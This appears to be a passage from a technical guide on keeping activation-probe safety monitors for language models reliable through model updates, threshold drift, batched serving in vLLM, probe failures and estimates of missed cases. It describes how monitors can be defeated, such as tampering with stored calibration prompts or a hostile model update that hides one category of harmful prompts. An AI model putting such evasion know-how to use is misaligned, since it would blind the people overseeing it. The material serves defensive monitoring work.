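LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Merging the correction into the weights made almost no difference to the probes, so the damage came from the fine-tuning rather than from how the model was served. The damage also varied greatly by task. Across all the changes, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons for personal information, but in only 8% for unsafe requests.

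The signal usually survived the update, as probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through both models, fits a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and computes w·(Ax) + b with the old probe. In a test of 216 cases, it repaired all 111 that were damaged, though recovering half the lost AUROC was enough to count as a repair.

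*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) instead describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts. Probes trained on these angles worked better after fine-tuning than ordinary probes did, but they can still fail on an unrelated model. When predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a maths problem, a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.52, while one trained on that model reached about 0.79.

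Some updates do much less harm than Duan's. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes for unsafe requests, trained on four base models, to eight successors. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used in training. A probe's score depends only on movement along w, so a large part of a rotation can leave the score unchanged.

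Differences in which tokens the probes read may explain part of the disagreement. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the reply begins, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of unformatted prompts. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well between base and final checkpoints when they read the text itself, but only partly when they read the position where the answer forms. The studies also used different models and training, so this explanation is a guess.

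The model's stage of training when the probe is built also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across Olmo checkpoints. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the directions were almost identical (cosine similarities of at least 0.998), but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. There is therefore more reason to doubt a probe trained on a base model than one trained on a fine-tuned checkpoint.

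### When AUROC holds and the threshold fails

Even if a probe still ranks cases well, its old threshold may be wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. An update from one instruction-tuned Mistral to the next had the opposite effect, and the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts instead of 74%, although its AUROC was still 0.973.

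The false positive rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in 11 of 18 comparisons. Eight of those 11 were among the nine comparisons that started from base models and used unformatted prompts. The other nine comparisons mostly started from models that were already fine-tuned and used their chat formats, so the study can't separate the effect of the update from that of the format.

A shift in the scores is enough to cause this. If harmless scores are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false positive rate at threshold T is

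F = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and T = 2.33, F is 1%. Suppose an update turns every score s into 1.1s + 0.5. Now μ = 0.5 and σ = 1.1, and F is 4.8%. The AUROC stays exactly the same, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

Shire and Kim turned this into a check that needs no new labels. The team runs its stored harmless prompts through the updated model and uses the formula to estimate how much F has changed. Across 156 comparisons at different layers, the check detected 92% of the cases in which F had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC detected 2%. The check correctly raised no alarm in 90% of the other comparisons.

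Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Resetting doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, though, and someone who can tamper with the stored prompts can disable the monitor. With a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

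New traffic can cause the same problem even if the model doesn't change. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one benchmark, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another.

### Attributing activations to the right request

Research code often processes one request at a time, but a serving engine such as vLLM combines many in a single pass. Each layer then produces one table of activations whose rows belong to different requests, and the arrangement changes at every step. *Undercurrent* describes how to keep track of which rows belong to which request.

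Suppose request A has a prompt of 600 tokens, of which the engine has already processed 512. Request B has a prompt of 40 tokens, and the engine has processed 55 tokens in all, including 15 of the reply. Counting from zero, the next pass might contain:

| Row | Request | Token position | Part of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A | 512 to 515 | Prompt |
| 4 | B | 55 | Reply |

A token's position is the number of tokens already processed for its request plus its row's offset within the request's group. If that is at least the prompt's length, the token belongs to the reply. The software has to recalculate this at every step from the engine's scheduling records. If it keeps assuming that row 4 belongs to B, it may soon score B on another user's activations and stop the wrong reply.

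A probe can also read the wrong vector at the right token. To save time, vLLM's Llama layers postpone adding the MLP output to the residual stream and return the two separately. Code that takes only the first gets just the MLP output. This vector has the expected number of dimensions, so the probe still produces a score, but the error in the vector is about as large as the activation itself. *Undercurrent* adds the two and compares the sum with a second engine's result, allowing a relative difference of at most 0.001.

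A saved probe may perform differently in new software. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports rerunning saved probes for seven models in its authors' current software. Five came within 2 percentage points of their published results, but the Mistral probe stopped 12% of attacks instead of 82%. Retraining it raised this to 80%.

However, small numerical differences are usually harmless. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of GPU and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, yet the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. A check for capture errors should therefore allow a small tolerance.

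### When a probe is slow or fails

An inline probe can stop a reply, but generation has to wait for the probe at every token it checks. An asynchronous probe takes activations from a queue and normally causes no delay. With *Undercurrent*'s vLLM connection, an inline probe can't stop a reply instantly, because the engine finishes its current step and usually produces at least one more token. While the engine waits for a probe with a time limit, every request in the batch waits too.

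The team also has to decide whether an inline probe that crashes or exceeds its time limit should fail open, which lets the reply continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops the reply and means a broken probe can take down the service. After five consecutive failures, *Undercurrent* logs a warning and switches the probe to its default mode, which has no time limit. A team that chose to fail closed should test this switch, because it changes the protection while the probe is failing.

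Failures in asynchronous probes are harder to notice. In one test, a probe took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to write a token. With a short queue that discarded the oldest entries, the probe processed 479 activations and lost 529. A monitor that looks for the highest-scoring token could easily miss it this way. Making the model wait for the probe preserved every activation but cut generation speed by about half. The monitor's alarms should therefore include the number of dropped activations.

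The latency measurements come from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a laptop processor. Every setup with normally fast probes stayed within 7% of the baseline speed, a difference too small to distinguish from noise, so timing the probes directly was more informative. A small neural network took 0.16 milliseconds per activation, so eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds needed to generate each token. If a GPU generated a token in 10 milliseconds and the probes took just as long as on the laptop, the overhead would be 13%, not counting the time to copy activations off the GPU. *Undercurrent* reports no GPU timings, and its vLLM connection is experimental and validated only with a single model worker. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents another open-source tool for vLLM.

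### Why flagged cases can't reveal misses

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations in a month. The monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 90 are real cases. The table shows two situations that would produce this result.

| | Good monitor | Poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 910 | 910 |
| Real cases missed | 10 | 810 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |

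The flagged conversations are the same in both columns, so the team can't tell which monitor it has by reviewing them, however carefully. The team has to look at conversations the monitor didn't flag.

If the behaviour is rare, a small random sample of unflagged conversations won't show whether the monitor is missing too many cases. With the poor monitor, about one unflagged conversation in 12,000 is a real case, so reviewers who read 3,000 would find none 78% of the time. Finding none would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of unflagged conversations that are real cases, which still allows 10,000 misses. The team would need to read about 37,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

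A second monitor can make the sample much larger. Suppose a language model reads 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, people check everything it flags, and they confirm 20 real cases. If the language model catches 80% of the cases the probe misses, the sample contained about 20/0.8 = 25. Scaling up gives

missed cases ≈ 25 × 9,999,000/300,000 ≈ 830

The estimated detection rate is then 90/(90 + 830), or about 10%. Sampling error alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 500 to 1,300 misses, but with the good monitor, the same review would usually find no real cases.

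The 80% is the weak point. The team has to measure it on cases the probe misses, and if both monitors overlook the same kind of case, the estimate will be too low. People should therefore also read some conversations that neither monitor flagged. Reading extra conversations from just below the threshold helps find near misses, but each of these needs less weight in the estimate because the team sampled them more heavily. The team also learns little from them about attacks that push the score far below the threshold.

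### A maintenance routine

Daily and after each software release, the team can send a fixed set of known cases through the live system and compare the scores with saved scores. Running the cases outside the live system would bypass the serving code, where capture errors occur. The set should include long and short conversations, and the team should send many at once so that requests join and leave the same batch.

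The test should also include harmful cases of every important kind. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and uses it to hide one category of harmful prompts from the monitor. In three of five runs for one category, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or the check on harmless prompts. A test with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three drops. These prompts have to stay secret and out of the model's training data. Shire and Kim didn't test an attacker who knew them.

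The team should track the mean, spread and highest percentiles of the scores separately for live traffic and the stored prompts. If only the live scores move, the traffic has probably changed. If the stored prompts' scores move too, the cause is the model, the prompt format or the capture software. The team should not adjust the threshold to keep the live flag rate constant, because a real rise in harmful requests would then raise the threshold. When Shire and Kim increased the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5% in a test of a similar method, the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%.

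After a model is fine-tuned, running the old probe and a newly trained one on both versions of the model helps show whether a change in scores comes from a real change in the model or from an outdated probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) made this comparison with truthfulness probes for 30 models fine-tuned to play personas. The average score fell by 0.35 with the old probe and by 0.29 with the new ones, so an outdated probe could explain only a small part of the change.

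The team can review unflagged traffic monthly, or more often on a large service. The table lists reasonable triggers for further tests, based on judgement rather than a published standard. The last column matters only if the team counts the circuit as evidence for the monitor.

| Change | Rerun the detection tests? | Rerun the circuit tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software or hardware | If known cases score differently | No, but fix any capture error |
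| Quantization | Yes, and check the threshold | If detection falls |
| System prompt or chat format | Yes, and check the threshold | If detection falls |
| Tokenizer | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning or a new checkpoint | Yes | Yes |
| New language, product or group of users | Yes, on that traffic | If detection falls there |
| More misses among known or sampled cases | Yes | If a capture error doesn't explain them |

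A company with many monitors may not be able to recheck them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the updated model. Rechecking the 30% of probes it ranked most at risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing the same number by simpler methods. A company can use such a ranking to decide which probes to test first, but it still needs to test the rest.

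The detection tests for a new checkpoint should use fresh replies from that checkpoint. Training may have changed how often the behaviour occurs, as it did between Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3, which would change the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor's score influenced training, the team also needs the monitor it kept out of training. Until the tests are finished, the company can keep serving the old checkpoint, or it can serve the new one with the monitor only recording alarms while another defence handles blocking.
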